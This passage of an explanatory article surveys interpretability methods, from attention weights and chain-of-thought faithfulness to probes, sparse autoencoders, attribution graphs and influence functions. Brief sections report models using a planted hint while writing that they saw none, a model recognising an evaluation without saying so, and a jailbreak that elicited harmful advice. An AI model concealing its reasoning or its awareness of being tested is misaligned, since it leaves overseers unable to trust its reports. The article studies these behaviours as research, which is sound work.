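|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were clearly better guides than the alternatives, except on the anaemia notes. This is good evidence that attention finds words useful for the task, but weaker evidence about why the original network gave a particular output, because a word that helps one model may not have determined another model's prediction.

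The two papers also assumed different definitions of explanation. Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful explanation, one that identifies the words responsible for the output. Attention weights alone can't provide that if very different weights give the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that some researchers only require a plausible explanation, so several can be acceptable and people have to judge them. They agreed that their results should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports failed attempts to train networks with different attention for question answering and sentence inference. The finding that attention is easy to change may therefore apply mainly to classification.

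Transformers, which now dominate language processing, have many layers of attention, and each layer mixes information between words. If this kind of mixing caused the weak correlations in recurrent networks, a heatmap from a single transformer layer deserves at least as much caution.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, helped design ProtoPNet. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that courts, hospitals and similar institutions should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones.

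Rudin first claims that explanations of a black box "must be wrong", because a separate explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. A surrogate model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users don't know when. A surrogate may also rely on the wrong features. Rudin's example is a linear model that the news organisation ProPublica fitted to COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, and that race may only appear to matter because it is correlated with age and criminal history.

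This premise is convincing for surrogates but not for every post-hoc explanation. The statement "At (1,1), setting either input alone to 0 leaves the output at 1" is exactly true of the small network, though it leaves out most of what the network does. Rudin separately criticizes incomplete explanations. In her example, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on one photograph of a dog, so neither shows why the network would choose one label over the other.

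Rudin argues that an interpretable model provides its own explanation, which is faithful because it is what the model computes. This is true of a short list of rules but only partly true of ProtoPNet, her example for images, because nobody can read how its convolutional layers determine that two regions are similar.

Rudin also calls it a "myth" that interpretable models must be less accurate. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition whose task was to build and explain a black box, an interpretable model performed equally well. Rudin suggests, as a general reason, that if many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is probably simple.

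The evidence is strong for tables of meaningful features, such as age or income. But experts designed the COMPAS score, so matching its accuracy doesn't show that rules can match a deep network. For images, Rudin acknowledges deep learning's large advantages, and ProtoPNet's results show that interpretability can still reduce accuracy by a few points. Her general reason gives no guarantee for any particular task. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) still lists the trade-off between performance and transparency as a point on which surveys agree.

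Rudin's last premise is that when mistakes are serious, a better model is worth the extra work. Complicated models also make human error more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. Rudin admits that interpretable models can require difficult computation and expert knowledge, and that companies earn more from secret models. She doubts that the market will solve the problem, because companies that sell flawed scores don't suffer the harm those scores can cause, such as imprisonment. She proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would require companies to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are.

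Neither rule would help where nobody knows how to build an interpretable alternative. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, wrote in 2026 that there is no known interpretable design for large language models and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. They still prefer interpretable models where feasible.

### Written reasoning in language models

Many language models write out their reasoning step by step, in what is called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like an explanation that anyone can read. It is more closely linked to the answer than a jointly trained justification is, because the model generates one token at a time and each new token depends on the text so far. But the answer can also depend directly on the question, through computation inside the network that never appears in the text, so the written steps could be essential to the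 answer or have no effect on it.

Researchers can test the text by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the answer is C. They run the question with and without the hint and select the cases in which the hint changes the answer to C. A faithful account should mention the hint in those cases, since it clearly had an effect. If the model would have answered C anyway, the hint would be as hard to credit as x1 at (1,1). *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment of this kind by Yanda Chen and colleagues, in which reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length, often mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), some models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using the hint.

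Models without this training seem to do worse. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts. The comparison used only one set of questions and one type of hint, which encourages agreement with the user.

A missing hint proves that the account is incomplete, but the steps that appear may still matter. To test this, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. If a model reaches the same answer despite a serious mistake in its steps, it probably didn't rely on them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* also inserts errors and examines how the model continues, and it finds that the influence of the reasoning depends on the task's difficulty.

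*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two teams that reported in 2025 that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. It also cites Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that the reasoning can be "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing long after its answer is fixed. Faithful and performative reasoning may look equally careful. There are therefore better grounds for trusting the written steps of a long calculation than those explaining why a model preferred one job applicant to another, since the model may not have needed written steps to choose.

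## Looking inside: neurons, concepts and circuits

A heatmap can show that the bed in a photograph led a network to the label "bedroom", but not what happened between the pixels and the label. A model-internal explanation explains this by naming parts of the network. Zhang, Han and colleagues count neurons, layers, attention heads (the separate attention units in a transformer layer) and circuits (subnetworks that carry out a particular task) among the possible parts. A neuron's activation is the value it takes on a given input, and the activations of a layer form a list of numbers, or vector.

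An explanation of this kind can claim that some information is present in the network, that the network uses it, and that a human label such as "striped" describes it correctly. Each claim needs its own evidence. Suppose we add a second hidden unit, `ReLU(x1)`, to the small network `f = 1 - ReLU(1 - x1 - 2*x2)` and give it an output weight of 0. The new unit holds the value of x1, so the information is present, but the network doesn't use it. The original hidden unit does affect the output, but "x1 is off" would be the wrong label for it, because the unit outputs 0 at (0,1), where x1 is off. "Both inputs are off" correctly describes when the unit is active for all four on/off inputs.

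### What makes a neuron fire

Activation maximisation searches for the input that activates a chosen neuron most strongly. For an image network, the search starts from random noise and computes the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to the pixels. It then changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. The aim is to find the input x that maximises this quantity:

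`activation(x) - lambda * penalty(x)`

The penalty keeps the picture looking natural, for example by discouraging sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and lambda sets the penalty's strength. Without a penalty, the search often produces a fine-grained pattern that activates the neuron but doesn't look like anything recognisable.

In the small network, a search starting at (0.2, 0.2) lowers both inputs until it reaches (0, 0), if inputs can't be negative. The hidden unit's activation rises from 0.4 to 1, which correctly suggests that the unit detects the absence of both inputs. A search starting at (1, 1) never moves, because the unit is off and its gradient is zero.

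Researchers can also collect the real photographs or passages that activate a neuron most. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, warn that a neuron's apparent meaning can change with the dataset that supplies the examples. Some neurons respond to several things. Cammarata recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Someone who saw only the cats would mislabel it. Strongly activating examples are therefore only partial evidence for a label, and they provide no evidence that the rest of the network uses the neuron.

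### What a layer contains

A probing classifier, or probe, tests whether information is present. Researchers run the network on labelled examples, such as sentences in the past or present tense, and record the activations h of one layer. They then train a small classifier on those activations without changing the network:

`probability = sigmoid(w . h + b)`

The sigmoid maps the weighted sum to a number between 0 and 1. If the probe works on new sentences, the layer contains the tense in a form that can be recovered with a weighted sum.

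A probe's score needs a baseline. In the small network, a probe on the hidden unit can tell perfectly whether at least one input is on. A probe for x1 alone is right for three of the four on/off inputs, compared with two for guessing, even though the unit can't distinguish (1,0) from (0,1). According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), early probing studies of language models often lacked proper baselines, and many probes appeared to extract more information from random word vectors than from trained ones. A large probe can also learn the task itself, and with enough layers it could recognise dogs from raw pixels. Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it. For example, a probe could easily read x1 from the unused unit.

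Some methods read a layer without labelled examples. The logit lens sends a middle layer's activations straight to the model's output stage, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, from 2026, uses gradients averaged over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions have very noisy gradients, which spoil the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, averages the gradients within each group and mostly ignores the groups that give poor readings.

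Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, goes from presence towards use. The following steps test whether stripes matter for the label "zebra":

1. Collect photographs of striped things and random photographs, and record one layer's activations for both sets.
2. Train a linear probe to separate the two sets. Its weights form the concept activation vector v, which points towards "striped".
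3. For each photograph of a zebra, calculate how the zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly along v: `sensitivity = v . (gradient of the zebra score with respect to the layer)`.
4. Report the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity. If 80 out of 100 are positive, the TCAV score is 0.8.
5. Repeat the procedure with random photographs in place of the striped ones, and dismiss the result if the scores are similar.

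Users can choose the concept after training, whereas a concept bottleneck needs its list of concepts beforehand. But the concept's label may still be wrong. For example, if the striped photographs also contain more grass than the random ones, v may point towards grass. The score also counts how often the sensitivity is positive, not how large it is, so a concept with a tiny effect can score 1.

A TCAV score can also reflect changes that the network cannot produce, as the small network shows. Let the concept be "at least one input is on". The hidden unit is lower for such inputs, so the concept vector v is -1. Lowering the unit raises the output, so the sensitivity is positive everywhere and the TCAV score is 1. At (1,1), however, the unit is already at 0, so the gradient describes the effect of making it negative, which is impossible for a ReLU.

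### What the network uses

Ablation replaces a component's activation, usually with zero or the component's average, and measures how much the output changes. It does for components what occlusion does for inputs. Activation patching takes the replacement from another run of the same network:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as one that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas.
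2. Run it on a contrasting prompt, with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas", and store the activations.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but copy one component's activation from the Oakland run.

If the answer changes from "Austin" to "Sacramento", the component carries information that the model uses to choose between them. Researchers can also copy from the clean run to the contrasting one to see whether the component is enough to bring "Austin" back.

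For the small network at (1,1), the result depends entirely on the replacement:

| Replacement for the hidden unit | Its value | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | 1 |
| Average over the four on/off inputs | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Value from the run on (1,0) | 0 | 1 |
| Value from the run on (0,0) | 1 | 0 |

The unit is the only route from the inputs to the output, but setting it to zero changes nothing because it is already at zero. The replacement acts like the baseline in feature attribution. Comparing with (0,0) gives the unit all the credit, while comparing with (1,0) gives it none.

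Patching a large model one component at a time takes too many runs, so researchers often estimate the effect with a gradient:

`estimated effect = (new activation - old activation) * df/d(activation)`

This is attribution patching, which Zhang, Han and colleagues group with gradient times input. One backward pass gives estimates for all components. For the small network, the estimate is (1 - 0) * (-1) = -1, which is exact because the output is a linear function of the hidden unit.

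Patching gives the most direct evidence that a model uses a component, but it can miss redundant components. If two components do the same job, replacing only one may change nothing, just as occlusion gives both inputs a score of 0 at (1,1). Patching also doesn't show what a component represents. The Dallas and Oakland runs differ in the city, the state and the spelling of the answer, so a component that changes the answer could represent any of these.

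### Sparse autoencoders

Neurons with several unrelated roles are hard to label. A common explanation for these mixed roles is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Suppose two neurons have the activations (1,0) for a cat, (0,1) for a dog and (1,1) for a car. Neither neuron has a single meaning, since the first fires for cats and cars and the second for dogs and cars. But three detectors that each take both activations as input could separate the three concepts.

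A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such detectors without labels. It turns a layer's activations x into a longer list z and then tries to rebuild x from z:

`z = activation function(x * W_enc + b_enc)`

`x_hat = z * W_dec + b_dec`

`loss = |x - x_hat|^2 + lambda * (number of non-zero entries in z)`

The entries of z are latents. Many papers call them "features", which is confusing because feature attribution uses that word for pieces of the input. The last term of the loss is a penalty that makes z sparse, so only a few latents are active at once. In the example, (1,1) could mean a car, or a cat and a dog together. The penalty favours "car" because it needs only one latent, which would be wrong if the photograph showed both animals. Sparsity is therefore an assumption about how the network represents things.

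The latents also depend partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same part of the language model Llama 3 8B and changed only the random starting point. The autoencoders had 131,000 latents each but shared only 30% of them. Paulo and Belrose conclude that latents are a useful way to break up a model's activity, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

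Language models now write most labels for latents, and tests check how well those labels predict when a latent is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether good scores on these tests show that a model has learned the concepts. They took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the trained weights with random numbers, and trained autoencoders on both the trained and randomized versions. A larger language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder, then judged whether the words marked in a passage matched a description.

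For the largest model, the random version scored about as well as the trained one. A control that gave each word a new random code every time it appeared scored close to chance. Heap and colleagues suspect that text already has a sparse structure, which even a random network preserves. An accurate label therefore doesn't prove that a latent belongs to a learned computation. However, latents from random networks mostly reacted to one or a few particular tokens, while those from later layers of trained networks reacted to a wider range.

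Cammarata disputes the reason for using autoencoders at all. In 2023 Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. Cammarata blames early tools and network designs for such results, not superposition. He reports that ordinary design improvements made 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer of one image network easy to interpret, with no change in its size or training data. He also argues that many neurons with apparently unrelated roles grew from one role into the next. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Without this history, a person could reasonably call the final neuron's roles unrelated. Cammarata presents all this as a working hypothesis.

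Another alternative replaces the latents with ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, some descriptions indicated that the model had recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so in its output. Training rewards descriptions that help the second model rebuild the activation and doesn't directly reward accuracy, so the researchers checked these cases with independent methods.

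### Steering against simpler baselines

If a latent represents a concept that the model uses, raising its value should bring that concept into the model's answers. Changing a latent in this way is called steering. The usual procedure is to set one latent to a high value, rebuild the layer's activations, and add back the part of the original activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

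In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with simpler methods on two Gemma 2 language models. They took 500 concepts from published descriptions of the autoencoders' own latents and had a language model write 144 training examples for each, half of them containing the concept. In the detection test, methods had to recognise the concept in new texts, some of which used a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, a language model judged whether each answer included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The combined score ranges from 0 to 2 and is low if any of the three is poor.

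| Method | Detection (chance 0.5, perfect 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent with that description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

Difference in means, which subtracts the average activations for texts without a concept from the average for texts with it, beat the autoencoders on both tests. Counting words also detected concepts far better than the latents whose descriptions matched those concepts, so many of those descriptions must have been poor.

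The probe was among the best methods at recognising a concept but among the worst at steering the network to produce it, so we need separate evidence that a concept is present in a network and that the network uses it. A probe can give weight to part of the network's activity merely to cancel out noise, just as a model of a disease can use age to correct a blood pressure reading. Pushing the activity in the direction of the probe's weights then has little to do with the concept. However, a low steering score doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the concept, because strong steering also damages the network's ability to follow instructions.

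Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders' results were partly due to automatic labels, which often describe single words and miss broader ideas. To test better labels, Jørgensen and Hansen matched latents in the larger Gemma model with tags people had given to Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept only the 50 best matches. Steering then came close to LoRA, a light form of retraining that had scored 0.615 in *AxBench*, but remained behind prompting. This is good evidence that some latents have both an accurate label and the expected effect. It is weaker evidence about typical latents, because the selection excluded most of them. Prompting controls the model better than steering but gives no information about its internal parts. Jørgensen and Hansen also regard steering as "controlled damage" and think it more useful for checking labels than for controlling products.

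### Circuits and attribution graphs

A circuit explanation describes how several components work together. Induction heads are a well-known example in language models. Given the sequence ABABA, some attention heads locate an earlier A, and others attend to the token that followed it, so the model predicts B. Researchers first found circuits like this largely by hand.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a more general procedure at Anthropic. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps between one prompt and one output token:

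1. Train a transcoder. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but its latents learn to reproduce what the neurons of a layer compute instead of copying the layer's activations. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent can contribute to the output of every later layer.
2. Put the transcoder in place of the neurons. In an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.
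3. For the prompt in question, fix the attention at its original values and add error terms, so that the replacement's output matches exactly.
4. Draw an arrow from each active latent to the later ones it affects, with the strength `activation of the source * weight from source to target`.
5. Remove minor parts. Cutting the number of latents and other points in the graph to a tenth typically loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.
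6. Group latents with related meanings, label the groups, and test the result by changing activations in the original model.

Each arrow is a gradient times input score, with a latent in place of the input, so the method shares a weakness of that score. A graph includes only active units, so for the small network at (1,1) it would show no path from the inputs to the output. As in relevance propagation, the output would be attributed entirely to its bias, although it is 1 because the inputs switched the hidden unit off.

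Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the procedure to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, using 30 million latents. The graph for the Dallas question contained the route through "Texas" that Amodei described and a shortcut straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used both at once. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" latents in the original model, it named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" latents with "California" ones, it answered "Sacramento". Replacing latents is the stronger test because suppressing them could change the answer in many ways, but only replacing a real intermediate step would be likely to produce "Sacramento".

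In another experiment, the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing them and activating a latent for "green" changed the predicted last word, but only when the researchers did this at the line break. This is strong evidence that the model had selected a rhyme in advance. Lindsey and colleagues found such latents in only about half of the poems they examined.

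They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases are successes. A graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same output as the original model in a different way. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model with a known circuit to show that a cross-layer transcoder can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of single steps, and that the sparsity penalty can encourage this. This kind of error would hide the "Texas" step rather than invent it, so it gives more reason to doubt apparent shortcuts than the two-step route. The original graphs also did not show why attention moved information from one word to another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added this explanation in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

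Labels are another weak point, because researchers chose and grouped them by hand. Two teams have automated this work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) gave descriptions of latents to a language model, which grouped them and found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. The researchers knew which step to expect in those questions, but this is not true of most prompts. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups components by what activates them and what they affect, and scores the written descriptions. It found groups in Llama 3.1 8B responsible for harmful advice after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. Changing the activity of these groups changed the model's behaviour.

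### What "mechanistic" means

Researchers usually call this work mechanistic interpretability, but they disagree about what the name covers. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses:

- the study of cause and effect inside a network, between its input and output;
- any study of a network's internal parts;
- the work of a particular community, many of whose members came from AI safety;
- all interpretability research.

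Patching is mechanistic in every technical sense of the word. Probing is mechanistic only if the term includes any method that examines a model's internals. LIME, which needs only inputs and outputs, is mechanistic only in the broadest sense.

Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, when he worked on image networks at OpenAI, to distinguish the study of circuits from the use of heatmaps. The distinction was useful for images, where heatmaps dominated. In 2021 Olah and his colleagues, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. Language researchers had been studying the inside of networks since at least 2016, using probes, analyses of single neurons and causal experiments. They had held a popular workshop since 2018, but the newcomers mostly published on blogs and forums. Until mid-2023 the two communities often didn't read each other's work.

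When the two groups met, language researchers complained that the newcomers were rediscovering old methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of activation patching, which a popular guide credited to a 2022 paper although two teams had applied it to neural networks in 2020. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the newcomers replied that their detailed account of mechanisms gave deeper insight. The work on induction heads partly supports them, because it explained how pairs of attention heads interact, while earlier studies had described only individual heads. But the split probably also delayed useful criticism. Language researchers were comparing probes with random networks by 2019, and Heap and colleagues published the same kind of check for autoencoders in 2025.

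The name "mechanistic interpretability" no longer separates the field from heatmaps either, since attribution graphs also rely on gradients. Mechanistic interpretability has spread, too. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to sort 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and counted 19% as mechanistic interpretability and 18% as feature attribution, with some overlap.

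Two of the best-known teams have moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team would focus on problems where it can measure progress. Lindsey (December 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. His team now prioritises work that could improve safety within 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal.

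## Explaining by training examples and by changed cases

An attribution graph can show that a language model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" through "Texas", but not which documents taught it that Dallas is in Texas. To find those documents, researchers have to go back to the training data. Influential training examples are one of several kinds of "example-based" explanation, which present a case instead of a score or a rule.

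Suppose a mail filter puts a bank's genuine letter in the junk folder. An engineer could look for four quite different things:

- similar cases, which are the training emails most like the letter;
- prototypes, which are a few typical spam emails, and criticisms, which are spam emails that the prototypes represent badly;
- influential examples, which are training emails whose removal would have changed how the filter treats the letter;
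- a counterfactual, which is the smallest change to the letter that would get it into the inbox.

Only a claim about influential examples is a causal claim about training. A counterfactual is a causal claim about the input, and the changed input need not exist in any dataset. The label "example-based" makes this difference easy to miss. For example, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) lists counterfactuals among the methods that explain a prediction through training examples.

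### Similar cases and prototypes

To find similar cases, a program usually compares activations in a later layer of the network and returns the nearest training examples. The result depends on which layer it compares. In the small network `f = 1 - ReLU(1 - x1 - 2*x2)`, the hidden unit outputs 0 at (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), so a search based on that unit treats the three inputs as the same case.

The training examples that most influence a prediction are often not the ones most similar to the input. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, compared two classifiers trained on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. The first was a simple classifier that relied on pixel distance. When it classified a test photograph of a fish, the training photographs closest to that photograph had the most influence, with nearby fish mostly helping and nearby dogs mostly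 hurting. The second was a deep network with only its top layer retrained. Some of the photographs that most helped it recognise the fish showed dogs that looked nothing like the fish, so a search for similar photographs would have missed them.

Prototypes summarise many cases at once. MMD-critic, which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2016, chooses them by making this quantity small:

`mismatch = average similarity within the data + average similarity within the prototypes - 2 * average similarity between the two`

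MMD-critic then selects criticisms from the parts of the data that the prototypes cover worst. If 90 photographs show sitting dogs and 10 show running dogs, a single prototype would probably show a sitting dog and the first criticism a running one. The network doesn't use these prototypes and criticisms in its computation, unlike the prototypes in ProtoPNet. MMD-critic describes only the dataset when it is applied to raw photographs. To learn about a network, users have to group the photographs by the network's predictions or measure similarity from its activations.

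### Leaving one example out

The direct way to test a training example's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the outputs. This is called leave-one-out retraining. Doing this for each of a million examples would take a million extra training runs.

Influence functions, a technique from statistics that Koh and Liang adapted to deep learning, estimate the result without retraining. They work out how the weights would shift if an example counted very slightly less, then assume that the shift continues at the same rate until the example counts for nothing:

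`change in weights ≈ H^-1 * (gradient of the loss on the example)`

The gradient shows how hard the example pulls on the weights. H is the Hessian, which contains the second derivatives of the total training loss. It measures how firmly the training data hold the weights in place. A second formula converts the change in weights into a change in the loss on the case that needs explaining:

`change in test loss ≈ (gradient of the test loss) . (change in weights)`

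A model with one weight is enough to check the estimate. For the points (1,1), (1,1) and (2,4), the model `y = w*x` has the smallest total squared error at w = 5/3. If the loss is half the squared error, each point's gradient is `x*(w*x - y)` and H is the sum of the squared x values, 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The gradient for (2,4) is -4/3, so the influence function predicts that removing this point will change w by -4/3 divided by 6, or -0.22. Refitting without the point gives w = 1, an actual change of -0.67.

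| Points removed | New w | Actual change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,4) | 1 | -0.67 | -0.22 |
| One (1,1) | 1.8 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| Both (1,1) | 2 | +0.33 | +0.22 |

The estimate for (2,4) is too small because H still includes the removed point, which contributes 4 of its 6 units. Taking that point out of H leaves 2 units, and dividing -4/3 by 2 gives the correct change of -0.67. Each (1,1) contributes only 1 unit, so leaving it in H causes little error.

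A point's share of H in this model is its leverage: 2/3 for (2,4) and 1/6 for each (1,1). Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, use a standard result for linear regression:

`actual change = predicted change / (1 - leverage)`

The prediction is therefore too small by a factor of 3 for the outlying point, but only by a factor of 1.2 for a point at (1,1). Looking for badly fitted points would not reveal this difference, because the line misses all three points by 2/3. Hu and colleagues prove that the prediction error can also put the wrong example at the top of the ranking.

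Influence functions can also misjudge the effect of removing a group of examples, because they add up the estimates for its members. Removing both copies of (1,1) changes w by 0.33, but the two separate removals add up to only 0.27, because the remaining copy partly makes up for the missing one. Effects can also cancel, so that removing two examples changes the output less than removing one of them. Hu and colleagues had better results when they removed one example, recalculated the scores and then chose the next.

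Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found the same underestimation in logistic regression on images, emails and sounds. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data and compared the predicted changes with the real ones. Taking each example's own contribution out of H made the predictions much more accurate with almost no extra computation. This correction is valuable because people often use influence scores to find unusual or wrongly labelled examples, for which the ordinary estimate is likely to be wrong. But the supporting theorem assumes a convex loss, one with a single valley, which neural networks rarely have.

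Even imperfect influence scores can reveal a fault that is hard to see in a model's weights. Koh and Liang took data on 20,000 diabetic patients and removed 20 of the 24 young children. Three of the four left had been readmitted to hospital. A model trained on the remaining data wrongly predicted readmission for many other children. Its weight for "child" did not stand out, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights. But for one of the misclassified children, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

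### Sharing the credit for training

Leave-one-out scores can miss redundant examples, just as occlusion misses redundant inputs. If the training data contain two copies of a decisive email, removing only one of them may change nothing.

Data Shapley handles duplicates by applying the Shapley value to training examples, so two examples that always contribute equally get equal scores. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, add the examples in random orders, retrain the model each time, and average the change in performance from each example. They stop partway through an order once further examples make almost no difference, which avoids many training runs.

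Ghorbani and Zou found wrongly labelled examples faster with these values than with leave-one-out scores, which did little better than random checking for two of the three models. They also valued the data from 22 British health centres, and the Nottingham data had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Older people are usually at higher risk, but the Nottingham patients with and without cancer did not differ significantly in age. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that this unusual sample misled the model.

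TracIn follows a single training run instead of comparing several. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, credit an example with the fall in the test loss at each step that used it. In practice they estimate this from checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training:

`score = sum over checkpoints of step size * (gradient of the loss on the example) . (gradient of the test loss)`

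Suppose training starts at w = 0 and uses the three points once, in order, with a step size of 0.1, and the test point is (1,2). The first (1,1) lowers the test loss by 0.195, the second (1,1) by 0.167, and (2,4) by 1.048. These numbers add up to the total fall in the loss. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2023 textbook, calls TracIn the Integrated Gradients of training examples.

The two identical points get different scores because w had already changed by the time the second one was used. Zhang and colleagues count this as an advantage over leave-one-out, whereas Ghorbani and Zou's rule requires equal scores. The checkpoint version gives identical points the same score because it ignores their order. Neither version predicts what would happen if an example were removed from training, since other examples might have taught the model the same thing.

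Datamodels treat training examples the way LIME treats words. Researchers train the network on many subsets of the data and fit a linear formula that predicts one output from which examples were present. Each example's coefficient is its score. TRAK approximates these scores with far fewer training runs by treating the network as if it were linear near its trained weights, compressing the gradients and applying a calculation similar to an influence function.

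The table shows how having each example affects the prediction at x = 1, with a prediction of 0 if there are no data. The signs are the reverse of those in the earlier table because that table shows the effect of removing an example.

| Method | What it estimates | (2,4) | Each (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Effect of adding the example to all the others | 0.67 | -0.13 |
| Influence function | The leave-one-out effect, without retraining | 0.22 | -0.11 |
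| Data Shapley | Average effect over all orders | 1.16 | 0.26 |
| Datamodel, all subsets | Average effect over all subsets | 1.07 | 0.17 |

The score for (1,1) changes sign because adding the point last lowers w slightly, while adding it first raises w from 0 to 1.

### Whether the estimates hold for deep networks

Deep networks break two assumptions behind influence functions, because their loss has many minima and engineers usually stop training before reaching one. The Hessian of a network with a million weights also has a trillion entries, so programs have to approximate its effect.

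Koh and Liang nevertheless reported a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in a convolutional network. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network had only 2,616 parameters and they tested only the 100 most influential examples for a prediction. They also continued training from the existing weights after removing each example, instead of retraining from scratch.

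In 2020 Basu and colleagues compared influence estimates with leave-one-out retraining in deeper networks and called the estimates "fragile" and often "erroneous". The accuracy depended on the network's width and depth, on training settings and on the test case. Bae and colleagues agreed that the estimates often fail to predict retraining, but argued that they answer a different question. They traced most of the mismatch to three causes:

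- Retraining from scratch can end in a different valley, while an influence function describes changes near the existing weights.
- Programs add a damping term to make the Hessian usable, which holds the weights near their old values.
- If training stopped early, retraining also changes the weights simply because it continues for longer.

Bae and colleagues defined another target, the effect of removing an example while keeping the network's predictions close to its existing ones. Influence functions matched this target well on a wide range of tasks. This result is a good reason to use the scores to find suspicious examples in a particular network. But it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a network trained without their photographs would have given the same answer.

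Retraining is a noisy standard because the result also depends on the random starting point. Researchers can average over many starting points, but this takes a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a check of 50 training examples that took 2,550 training runs of a small language model.

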